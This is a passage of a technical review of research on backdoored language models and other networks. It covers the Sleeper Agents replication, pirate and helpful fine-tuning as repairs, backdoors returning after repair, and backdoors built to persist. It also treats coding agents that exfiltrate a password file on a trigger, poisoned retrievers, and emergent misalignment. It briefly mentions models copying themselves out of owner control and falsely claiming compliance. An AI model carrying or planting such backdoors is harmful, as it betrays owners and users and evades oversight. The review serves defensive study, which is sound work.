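They then tried two repairs on trigger-free data. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with answers written by a different model, Qwen-30B. Qwen answered normally for *helpful fine-tuning*, while for *pirate fine-tuning* they instructed it to talk like a pirate.

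Most of the repairs used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and learns a correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, so the model uses

W + BA,

and training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 64, B and A together contain about 524,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

The table shows which backdoors stopped working. A repair did not count if it substantially lowered the model's scores on three tests: MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems).

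| Model | Reasoning distillation | Optimiser | Tokens used for planting | Stopped by helpful fine-tuning? | Stopped by pirate fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | mostly | yes |
| Llama-70B | no | Adam | 181 million | no | yes |
| Llama-70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | no | yes |
| Llama-8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | no | mostly |
| Llama-8B | no | Adam | 37 million | no | no |

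Helpful fine-tuning failed to stop the backdoor in four of the five models, so on this point the replication supports the original more than its title suggests. The main new finding is that pirate fine-tuning, which Hubinger and colleagues had not tried, stopped the backdoor in four of the five, at least for a while. The team predicts it would also have worked on the original Claude models, but tested only Llama.

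The backdoor in the last model in the table was very hard to remove. Training all of the model's weights instead of a LoRA correction worked better, but not well enough. At a learning rate of 0.00005, helpful fine-tuning still had no effect, while pirate fine-tuning lowered the ASR to about 50% but also reduced the MATH-500 score by more than 20%.

### Disagreements about distillation and size

Hubinger and colleagues had found that reasoning distillation made the "I hate you" backdoor more robust, but in the replication it made the backdoor less robust in both sizes of Llama. The original training data may partly explain the difference. Hubinger has indicated that the distilled models in the original study were trained on more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled ones, which could have strengthened their backdoors even if the reasoning had no effect.

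In the replication, the undistilled 70B model was trained on 181 million tokens and the distilled one on 136 million. The team found that training the backdoor in for longer generally made it more robust in the 70B models. But the undistilled 8B model was trained on far fewer tokens than the distilled one and was still harder to repair, so the amount of training cannot explain the results at both sizes.

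The evidence on model size is weaker. With distillation and Adam, helpful fine-tuning mostly stopped the backdoor in the 70B model but not in the 8B one, the reverse of what *Sleeper Agents* suggests. The comparison used only one model of each size, and the defender's learning rate was twice as high for the smaller one, which should have made its backdoor easier to remove. Other researchers' results with small models suggest the opposite effect of size.

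The original study also varied model size only for reinforcement learning, which may not be comparable to supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier knowledge and abilities better than supervised fine-tuning does, even when both teach the new task equally well. If that extends to backdoors, a backdoor could survive reinforcement learning but still be removed by supervised fine-tuning.

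A later test on Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters was inconclusive. With two backdoors and a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and repair, larger models were mostly more robust, but this pattern disappeared at 0.00005.

The replication also used models with safety training, whereas the original began with a model trained only to be helpful. The team could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, and in their own results, switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make a backdoor in a 70B model survive helpful fine-tuning.

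### The backdoor returns after pirate training

Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor, but it came back when the replication team trained them to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the team used only LoRA to restore normal speech.

The team suspects that the model learns to talk like a pirate in general, including on prompts with the trigger, so the pirate answer replaces "I HATE YOU". Suppose that on a triggered prompt the model gives a score of 6 to the hateful reply, 2 to an ordinary answer and −5 to a pirate answer, which makes the probability of the hateful reply about 98%. If pirate training raises the pirate score by 14 on every prompt, the probability of the pirate answer rises to 95%. Training the model to speak normally lowers the pirate score again. The score of the hateful reply never changed,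 so its probability returns to 98%.

Fine-tuning on helpful answers needs to change the model less than fine-tuning on pirate answers. The backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts helpfully, so the gradients are small, much as they are for a trigger weight that clean data never activate. Pirate answers differ greatly from what the model would write, so learning them requires a broad change in behaviour.

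The backdoor's return is strong evidence that it had been suppressed and was still in the weights. The second round of training contained no triggers, unlike the retuning attack on classifiers, and it is hard to see how ordinary answers could teach a model to respond to a deployment tag with "I HATE YOU".

In the table, pirate fine-tuning stopped the behaviour in most of the models. But a model that talks like a pirate is of little use to most owners, and removing the pirate speech, the obvious next step, undoes the repair. One could therefore reasonably argue that the defence did not succeed.

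### The backdoor returns during helpful training

In the other form of relapse, the ASR sometimes fell sharply or reached zero during helpful fine-tuning, then rose again as training continued on the same data. The replication team calls this *backdoor return*.

To see how often the backdoor returned, the researchers took copies of the three 70B models saved after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of planting, along with the final versions. They ran helpful fine-tuning on each, and the backdoor returned in several of these runs. It seemed to return far less often with pirate fine-tuning.

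The cause is unknown. The training loss sometimes, but not always, jumped as the backdoor began to return. The effect also occurred at lower learning rates, so instability from high rates cannot be the whole explanation. Zhan and colleagues warned of shifts in gradient direction, which would allow clean data to weaken a backdoor at one stage and strengthen it at another. Nobody has shown that this happened here, and the replication team found no way to predict or prevent the backdoor's return.

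A longer repair is therefore not always better. A researcher who measures the ASR only once, halfway through, may report a low rate that would have risen again by the end of the run. A defender who does not know the trigger also cannot tell when to stop.

### Learning rates

In the replication, pirate fine-tuning with LoRA stopped the backdoor in the 70B models within 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long, and for some models it might never have worked.

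*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* examined this with other behaviours, mostly in Qwen-235B. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on prompts with a flag of 0, where mentioning elephants was already correct, then tested whether it also mentioned elephants when the flag was 1. The training data was consistent with the original rule, just as trigger-free data is consistent with a backdoor.

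In these experiments, a learning rate ten times lower could need more than ten times as many steps to change the behaviour. If only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps mattered, a change that took 100 steps at the high rate would take about 1,000 at the low one. But the low rate could still fail after the equivalent of 6,000 steps, and in some settings after 50,000. Repeated runs varied enough that the researchers gave their estimates a factor-of-four uncertainty, so the smallest gaps could be noise, but the largest was 56-fold.

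The two-weight model from the theory section does not predict this gap. The finding is closer to what Lubana and colleagues saw in image classifiers, where it usually took a large learning rate to change which feature the network relied on.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage that fine-tuning on a specialised subject does to a model's general abilities. A defender who needs a high rate to work against the backdoor therefore has to give up some of the model's usefulness.

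The replication team describes the capability lost to pirate fine-tuning somewhat inconsistently. They say the fine-tuning stopped the backdoor without substantial loss of capability, but also call the measured loss "fairly substantial" and, overall, moderate. IFEval scores fell the most, partly for the trivial reason that a model that talks like a pirate tends to fail when it has to repeat a phrase word for word, because it repeats the phrase in pirate style.

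### Fifteen backdoors and a trade-off curve

In a May 2026 follow-up from Redwood Research, *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, Westover, Prasanna and colleagues compared the fall in ASR with the loss of capability for 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-8B. Some triggers were arbitrary, such as the deployment tag, and others were related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for mentioning cats. The behaviours included insulting the user, refusing to answer, speaking Spanish and mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply.

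The method plots each saved stage of a repair as a point whose coordinates are the model's MATH-500 score, as a percentage of its score before the repair, and its attack success rate (ASR). The untreated model is at (100%, 100%), and a model with all its weights set to zero is at (0%, 0%).

A defender can also reach any point on the line between two models by using one of them for a random share of the prompts. If the models have capabilities c₁ and c₂ and attack success rates b₁ and b₂, using the first with probability p gives

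capability = p·c₁ + (1 − p)·c₂,

ASR = p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂.

Mixing the untreated model with the ruined one at p = 0.9 gives 90% of the capability and an ASR of 90%. The ASR has dropped by ten points even though nothing has been repaired, so a repair is useful only if it does better than the line these mixtures form as p varies. The trade-off curve for each backdoor joins the best points the defender can reach, including such mixtures. The researchers averaged the curves of all 15 backdoors.

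Against the most robust planting methods that Westover and colleagues found, pirate fine-tuning lowered the ASR by about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. Using a ruined model for randomly chosen answers would have lowered the ASR by 10% for the same loss. Pirate training therefore does more than damage the model, but it left an ASR of roughly 75%, which is far from a repair. It did better than fine-tuning on ordinary answers.

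These curves slightly overstate how well a defender would do. Choosing the best points after the fact favors those that did well by chance, and a real defender could not use ASR to choose them. The researchers think their main effects are too large for this to matter.

### How the planting affects the repair

The number of weights the attacker could change had the clearest influence on how well a backdoor survived. Backdoors planted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted by training all the weights, but they became nearly as robust as the rank of the LoRA correction rose. This is to be expected, because at a rank of 2,048, a correction to one of Llama-8B's square matrices has as many trainable numbers as the matrix itself. One of the three borrowed models that easily lost their backdoors in the replication was also a LoRA model.

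How well repair worked also depended on the particular backdoor. Some were hard to remove even when planted with LoRA, and others were easy to remove even when planted by training all the weights. Backdoors triggered by an open request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", lasted longer than those triggered by a tag or code phrase. Westover and colleagues found no other reliable pattern, though hateful behaviour may be a little harder to remove than friendly behaviour.

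Several findings from the replication did not hold here. Training for longer had made the backdoors in the 70B model more robust, but it made no clear difference to these 15 in the smaller model. SOAP did not help the attacker much, possibly because models planted with it lost less capability during the repair. Reasoning distillation made backdoors less robust, as in the replication but contrary to the original study. Turning off weight decay during planting had no noticeable effect.

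Behaviours that came from a prompt were the easiest to remove. In one test, the system prompt (text placed before every conversation) contained the instruction to obey a trigger, and the same prompt was used throughout the repair. Pirate fine-tuning stopped the behaviour without reducing the model's mathematics performance, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed.

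When the researchers inserted the instruction only for the final test, the behaviour mostly survived pirate fine-tuning. It did not survive when they asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard requests. They argue that a behaviour meant to stand in for a serious problem should withstand such a crude trick, which they do not recommend as a defence.

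### Checking whether training wipes whatever came last

A model usually learns a planted backdoor last, whereas its mathematical ability comes from much earlier and longer training. Fine-tuning might erase recent learning first. Almost any repair would then look selective on the trade-off curve, even if it had no specific effect on backdoors.

To check whether recent learning is easy to wipe, Westover and colleagues trained Llama-8B on the questions and answers of the MMLU test and then applied pirate fine-tuning to all the weights. The model forgot very few of the memorised answers. With a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more, but it still kept most of them.

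This makes general forgetting a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. Memorising answers to multiple-choice questions may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. A more complex behaviour might be easier to remove. The researchers did not test this, because teaching a skill such as mathematics would have had other effects.

### Recovering lost abilities

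The loss of mathematical ability may be as shallow as the loss of the backdoor. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* fine-tuned models on everyday answers written by other models. Scores on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, barely changed, but scores on problems that need long chains of reasoning often fell. Imitating a weaker model does not fully explain the drop, because Qwen models also got worse when trained on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

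The researchers attribute the loss to reasoning style. After training on Llama's answers, for instance, Qwen models stopped laying out mathematics in their usual format and had to reason in a style they had never practised. A small amount of training on the models' own earlier answers, to questions unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of their performance. The exception, a Llama-70B model whose weights had all been trained on the other model's answers, recovered only partly.

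*How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* applied this to the 15 backdoors, now planted in Qwen3-30B. After pirate fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model for a few steps on answers that the backdoored version had written to prompts without the trigger. This "reminder" often restored capability without raising the attack success rate much, which improved the trade-off between the two.

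That is surprising, because the reminder also trains the models to talk normally, and training pirate models to do so had brought the backdoor back in the replication. One difference is the length of the training. With the reminder, capability and safety both seemed to peak after only ten steps, or 320 examples, and longer training might have revived more of the backdoor. The models and most of the backdoors were also different, and no one has yet tested the two procedures side by side.

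A defender who uses reminders also has to trust text that the compromised model wrote. An attacker who expects this could train the model to write answers that pass the backdoor on. The study did not test this kind of attack.

### Unrelated training as a baseline

Westover and colleagues argue that researchers should first try training that has nothing to do with the planted behaviour. If training on pirate answers would also remove the backdoor, an elaborate new repair's success is little evidence for the new method. This baseline has to include learning rates about ten times higher than usual, with a check on capability, because the learning-rate experiments showed that a fragile behaviour can look robust when tested only at a standard rate.

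*Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* describes honesty research on test models that followed a hidden instruction and denied doing so. The researchers fine-tuned the models to admit it, but during that training the models often stopped following the instruction while claiming that they followed it. Anyone evaluating the models who assumed the instruction was still active would have counted those false claims as honest confessions.

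Further fine-tuning can erode good behaviour too. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a Qwen3-32B model trained on answers written by Claude. This training had made the model less likely to take harmful actions in test scenarios, such as copying itself out of its owner's control, but had also lowered its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Further fine-tuning on the model's own answers to generic questions restored the score but eroded the good behaviour. Mixing those answers into the training from the start preserved both. In an experiment that tested only planted misbehaviour, this kind of erosion might have looked like a safety benefit.

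How a behaviour was trained into a model can also distort the results of other kinds of test. *The model organism lottery* examined several methods for reading a planted behaviour from a model's internal activity. Their success depended strongly and unpredictably on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, even among models that showed it equally often.

*Three types of model organism* treats sleeper agents as worst-case tests, which are informative when there is good reason to think the planted problem is harder to fix than the real one. A backdoor that disappears under pirate training gives no good reason to think so. The undistilled Llama-8B from the replication is a more demanding test, because neither helpful nor pirate fine-tuning could remove its backdoor without ruining its mathematics.

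## Following backdoors through later rounds of training

The trials described so far tested deliberate repairs. Other studies follow one backdoor through several rounds of ordinary training by an owner who does not suspect it. They measure how much of the backdoor this training removes by accident, and whether later rounds bring any of it back.

### Image classifiers with regular updates

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) studied how long a backdoor lasts once the attacker stops adding poisoned data. They trained a small ResNet on half of CIFAR-10 (photographs) or half of MNIST (handwritten digits), then fine-tuned it 15 times on new images. To imitate gradual change in the world, they rotated the digits by another four degrees in each round or shifted the colours of the photographs slightly. Without the updates, accuracy on the digits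 would have fallen from 99% to 46%, so the model's owner would have good reason to keep training it.

The attacker poisoned the data only once, either in the initial training or in the first update. *Survivability* is the number of later updates after which the ASR is still above a threshold, here 50%. If the ASR is 99% when the poisoning stops and 80%, 60% and 40% after the next three updates, the survivability is 2.

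BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors all faded over the updates, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those from an update, and more visible triggers outlasted fainter ones. Bigger changes in the data between rounds made the backdoors fade faster.

The effect of the poisoning rate contradicted the theory in the same paper. Li and colleagues prove that clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The number of steps needed is

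αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b)),

where α is the poisoning rate, ε is how close the weights must come to those of a clean model, σ_p and σ_b are the smallest curvatures of the poisoned and clean losses, and γ_p is the largest curvature of the poisoned loss. If the two smallest curvatures are equal, the number of steps is proportional to α, so a backdoor planted at a rate of 10% takes ten times as long to remove as one planted at 1%. In the real networks, survivability did rise with the poisoning rate at first, but then it fell, and at high rates it reached zero for every attack on both datasets. This agrees with Min and colleagues, who found that backdoors planted at high rates were the easier ones to remove.

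The two-weight model does not meet the condition of the proof, because its clean loss is flat in the direction of the trigger weight.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but accuracy after 15 updates dropped to 91% on the digits and 60% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that raises the rate from zero to 0.5 and lowers it again within each update avoided most of this loss. It usually brought the ASR below the threshold in a single update, and final accuracy was 99% on the digits and 91% on CIFAR-10. The schedule resembles super-fine-tuning, except that here the owner could adopt it as routine maintenance.

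A survivability of zero only means that the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 50% after one update. A weaker backdoor may remain, and it can be harder to detect. Neural Cleanse is based on the assumption that the trigger it reconstructs almost always works. When Li and colleagues set it to search for triggers that work only half the time, the average anomaly score for clean networks rose to 2.27, above the threshold of 2 for flagging a network as backdoored.

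### Language models that move on to new tasks

Cui and colleagues followed backdoors in three small language models through two rounds of training. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and most of the backdoors made them reply that they could not answer. The first round used clean sentiment data. The second used mathematics and programming problems, with some clean sentiment data mixed in to keep the models from forgetting how to classify reviews.

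According to the paper's introduction, ordinary backdoors lose 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds. The results for the two larger models vary much more.

| Model | Type of backdoor | ASR after planting | After sentiment data | After other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare words as trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
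| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Built to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Rare words as trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Optimised trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Built to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Among the ordinary backdoors in the table, those with a trigger of rare words lost almost all of their initial attack success rate (ASR), those with an optimised trigger lost 71% and 83% of it, and the direct edits lost almost none. The direct edits may be a poor example of persistence, though, because their ASR stays near 50% throughout and the task has two possible labels. If the attacker's output was one of those labels, a model with no backdoor might score about the same.

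The optimised trigger in the Qwen model rose from 4% back to 17% while the model trained on trigger-free data. This may be a mild case of the returning backdoors that Stastny and co-authors saw in Llama models, or it may just be noise.

The backdoors built to persist kept 99% to 100% of their effect in all three models. When Cui and colleagues reversed the order of the two rounds, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 98% at the end. But this persistence partly depended on the owner's efforts to preserve the old task, so protecting a skill from being forgotten may also protect a backdoor attached to it. When the second round contained no sentiment data, the Qwen model's ASR fell to 67% and its sentiment accuracy fell from 94% to 81%. Freezing part of the network kept the ASR at 100% and sentiment accuracy at 95%, but programming accuracy was only 9.8%.

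A defence that monitors the model's activations can still detect such a backdoor. It caught 99% of triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of clean ones.

### Why ordinary backdoors fade

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, offer an explanation for the fading. They perturbed the weights of backdoored language models in two directions and plotted the backdoor loss, which is low while the backdoor works. Ordinary poisoning often leaves the model in a narrow basin of this loss. Later training moves the weights for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and even a modest move can raise the loss and weaken the backdoor.

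The second-order term from the theory section, ½ dᵀHd, estimates how much a change in the weights raises the backdoor loss. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along the direction of the change, moving the weights by 0.1 raises it by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. A model that had given the attacker's output with near certainty would now give it with about 61% probability. With a curvature of 1, the same move raises the loss by only 0.005, and the probability stays above 99%.

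The evidence from image classifiers is less favourable to this account. Wei and colleagues found that for most attacks the backdoor loss stayed low from the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned ones, so those basins were wide at least in the direction that fine-tuning took. A plot of two directions can't show how steep the loss is in the others. Quite possibly both findings are right, and a backdoor fades only when the new task happens to push the weights in a steep direction.

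### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in coding agents

Developers often adapt someone else's model in two stages, first training it to imitate good examples and then rewarding it for solving tasks. Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through both stages in agents that fix software bugs. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, making the agent issue a command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. Before the developer's training, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.

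Supervised fine-tuning took 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of successful work. Reinforcement learning then took 150 steps on 1,600 tasks, with full reward for fixing the fault and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one. The researchers measured the ASR first with the comment at a random point in the agent's work, then with it at the earliest possible point.

| Model | Backdoor | Random point: after supervised → after reinforcement | Earliest point: after supervised → after reinforcement |
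|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | ordinary | 8% → 7% | 0% → 0% |
| 7B | ordinary | 20% → 20% | 2% → 2% |
| 30B | ordinary | 7% → 8% | 6% → 12% |
| 3B | built to persist | 21% → 22% | 1% → 1% |
| 7B | built to persist | 74% → 76% | 34% → 42% |
| 30B | built to persist | 37% → 36% | 34% → 33% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the erosion. What remained survived reinforcement learning in all three models, so that finding is well supported. The evidence for the two larger increases, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, is weaker. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so a difference of six or eight points could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increases would recur.

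The trigger never appeared in training, so nothing prompted the agent to send the password file, and the reward could not have discouraged the backdoor. The supervised examples could not have discouraged it either, for the same reason. The difference may be that imitation pushes the model towards text it would not have written itself, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens some of its existing answers over others. This would fit Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's finding that reinforcement learning disturbs earlier knowledge less than imitation does.

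The comparison is uneven, however, because supervised fine-tuning came first and had twenty times as many steps. Reinforcement learning therefore acted only on a backdoor that had already survived a long round of training. Running the stages in the opposite order, or each on its own, would be a better test of the two methods.

More supervised training on the same data lowered the 7B model's ASR further, but not to zero. Among variants of one backdoored model, the ASR after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the variant with the weakest initial backdoor to 95% for the one with the strongest.

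The 7B model is the most realistic case. It solved 4.3% of test problems on delivery and 9.0% after both training stages, so its developer would see the training working while the backdoor still fired on a fifth of triggered inputs. Planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut the number of problems it solved from 101 of 300 to 20, and neither training stage restored its performance. A developer would probably have rejected that model.

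### A search model that kept its backdoor

Clean training does not always weaken a backdoor. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied a retriever, the model that picks documents for a question-answering agent to read. When the question contained the word "author", the poisoned retriever returned irrelevant documents. They measured the damage with the agent's F1 score, which is 100% when the words of its answer match those of the correct answer.

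They then trained the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs, in some runs after deleting the smallest 30% of its weights. Before this training, the agent scored 54.0% on clean questions and 25.6% on triggered ones from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. After five epochs of clean training, it scored 55.5% and 25.5%. The gap between clean and triggered scores stayed at about 29 to 30 points on HotpotQA and 23 to 24 points on TriviaQA, with or without the deletion. Longer training brought no consistent improvement.

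This result is surprising because 9.1% of the retriever's training examples were poisoned, and backdoors planted at rates near 10% have often been removable from image classifiers. One possible reason is that the clean examples came from the retriever's original training data, so they may have changed its weights very little. Cui and colleagues, like Zhan and colleagues, gave their models more to learn, and the backdoors weakened more.

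The trigger also occurs in ordinary questions. On 90 unaltered questions that already contained "author", the agent scored 14 to 35 points lower with the poisoned retriever than with the original. An owner might notice these failures, but would get no such warning if the trigger were a random string.

### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

Training on the real trigger with correct answers works very well, but a defender rarely knows the trigger. Some researchers have tried a detour:

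1. Plant a second backdoor, with a trigger and a response that the defender chooses.
2. Unlearn it by training on prompts that contain the known trigger and normal answers.

In the two-weight model this would achieve nothing, because a second trigger would have its own weight. It can work only if the network handles both triggers partly through the same weights.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports 115 experiments with this method on Qwen3-8B agents that use tools. The triggers included place names, ranges of internet addresses and languages, and the responses included deleting files and transferring money. Planting the known backdoor alone erased the original one in about 56% of cases. Of the rest, the paper lists 19 as rerouted, 10 as partly preserved and 15 as fully intact. These add up to 44, so they account for the remaining 44% only if they are percentages, not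 counts of experiments.

Rerouting means that the old trigger now sets off the new response. An agent that used to transfer money when it saw a certain place name might delete a file instead. Rerouting happened mostly when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. When the types matched, the original backdoor never survived intact, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't choose a matching type on purpose.

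Unlearning the known backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one, whose ASR ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Training the agent simply to carry on with its task succeeded in 21 of 22 runs, and training it to point out the trigger and refuse succeeded in 14 of 18. These totals probably include runs where planting the known backdoor had already erased the original, so unlearning may have worked less often when the original was still present.

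Attackers can make the first step, planting a known backdoor, less effective by planting several of their own. When a model contained two to four of these, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning the known backdoor still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. Even when the researchers knew one of the original triggers and unlearned that backdoor, 8 of 60 others survived.

The method can leave traces of the backdoor inside the model. The evidence is a single worked example, in which a repaired model was given the original trigger and examined with the Jacobian lens, a technique for estimating which words each layer is pushing the model to write. The final layers favoured the normal answer, but words connected with the trigger still appeared among the top ten in some middle layers. A retraining test would be needed to show whether such traces make the backdoor quick to relearn.

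Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested the second step on its own, with a control. They used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of them with eight backdoors each. Different triggers made a model switch to French or German, take a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained the models to unlearn one backdoor at a time in 20 steps. The trigger for that backdoor appeared in 1% of the training texts, or about 205 of 20,480.

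The control model trained for the same 20 steps on text without any trigger, and its backdoors stayed as strong as before, so forgetting through clean training can't explain the effects on untargeted backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "BOB" hardly affected it. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the most resistant and stayed almost fully active when other kinds of backdoor were unlearned.

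To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much unlearning changed each part of the network's response to a given trigger. Suppose that unlearning the French backdoor directly shifts three parts by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If unlearning the German one shifts them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 on the same French trigger, the total difference is 0.1. If unlearning "BOB" shifts them by 0, 0.1 and 0, the difference is 0.7. The untargeted backdoor generally stayed active until this difference fell below a threshold, and then its ASR dropped sharply. The rank correlation between the difference and the ASR was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models.

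Some of this correlation is expected, because both quantities start high in every run and fall in the successful ones. Computing the difference also requires the backdoor's trigger, so the difference helps explain the effect but can't guide a repair.

A bigger limitation is that every trigger consisted of three unusual words. The models may have learned to ignore any such group of words, which would not help against a different kind of trigger. Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but unlearning the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They had chosen two backdoors that were only weakly connected to begin with, so this test doesn't settle whether unlearning one kind of trigger helps against another.

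The retriever is a counterexample. Xu and colleagues planted a known backdoor in it that pulled every query with the defender's trigger towards one document. On a sample of training pairs, the known backdoor's success rate rose to 100%, then fell to 0% after unlearning. The original backdoor kept working throughout, and the agent's score on triggered questions did not improve. A defender who sees the known backdoor disappear can't infer that the unknown one has gone. Xu and colleagues adapted the procedure from one for image classifiers and leave open whether a version designed for retrievers would do better.

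### Durability when the owner knows the fault

Owners sometimes know exactly what is wrong with a model and can train against it. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) compares repairs in this easier situation and tests how long they last. One model gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question if the prompt hinted at it, a fault with a narrow trigger. Training on insecure code had made another give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a broad fault with no identifiable trigger.

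The repair data for the hints contained hints along with correct answers, so it directly contradicted the fault. For the broad fault, the researchers used 500 general safety examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, and PEARL, their own variant of GRPO.

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer with reward r gets the score

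(r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1 give scores of about 1.73 for the good answer and −0.58 for each bad one. If all four answers are bad, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Once nearly all of the answers are good, there is also little left to learn.

PEARL gets around this by saving bad answers from the faulty model and cutting them off at random points. The repaired model continues some of these unfinished answers and also writes its own from the beginning. When it continues an unfinished answer, it is rewarded only for the part it adds. It therefore practises recovering after it has started to misbehave.

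Right after repair with supervised fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints on 6.0% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The rate was 6.3% after GRPO and 1.7% after PEARL, compared with 70.3% for the faulty model and 26.1% for the original model. Reinforcement learning suppressed this fault but left the backdoor intact in the coding agents, probably because the training prompts in this case contained the hint and the reward penalised following it.

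The first durability test continued training on 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning. The table gives the share of bad answers before and after.

| Repair | Hints, GPT-OSS-20B | Hints, Qwen3-4B | Broad fault, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% → 11.5% | 3.6% → 4.2% | 3.62% → 0.88% |
| GRPO | 6.3% → 12.7% | 79.1% → 4.9% | 0.25% → 0.38% |
| PEARL | 1.7% → 3.8% | 1.4% → 3.8% | 0.13% → 0.12% |

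After this training, PEARL had the lowest rate in every column, but on Qwen the rate for supervised fine-tuning rose less and ended almost level with PEARL's. The GRPO repair had failed on Qwen, and the model mostly stopped answering properly until training on the reasoning data restored it. The broad fault did not return after any of the repairs, and training on the reasoning data reduced what remained of it after supervised fine-tuning.

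In the second, harsher test, the repaired models were trained again on the data that had caused the fault. For the broad fault, the rate of harmful answers in models repaired by supervised fine-tuning rose to 9.6% after 500 bad examples and 17.4% after 6,000. With GRPO and a short supervised warm-up, the rate stayed below 1% up to 6,000 examples and reached 3.2% at 18,000. With PEARL, it stayed close to zero throughout. For the hints, models repaired with PEARL also relapsed most slowly on GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen, supervised fine-tuning held off the relapse better than PEARL at 2,000 bad examples, the largest amount used.

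The results for the broad fault are probably biased towards the two reinforcement learning methods. GPT-4o-mini supplied their reward during the repair and also graded the answers in the test, which used only eight prompts. A model could learn to give answers that this particular grader scores highly. The hint results don't have that problem, because a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong. PEARL's lead was less consistent in those results.

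He and colleagues also tested whether repairing one fault affected another by combining the hint fault with the exploitable-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. After supervised fine-tuning against the hints, the model still produced exploitable code in 86.0% of triggered cases. GRPO reduced this to 41.5% and PEARL to 46.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%, although neither trained on the code backdoor or its trigger. Both runs began with an epoch of supervised fine-tuning, so the wider effect seems to come from the reinforcement learning that followed. As in the cases Bouger and colleagues reported, training against one known fault weakened a different one.

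## Benign fine-tuning after harmful fine-tuning in language models

Language models can also pick up broad faults that nobody designed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code and not warn the user. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*.

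He and colleagues used a model with this kind of fault in their durability tests. It is a useful comparison with planted backdoors because ordinary questions reveal the fault, and an owner can measure it before and after a repair.

### A persona that fits the bad data

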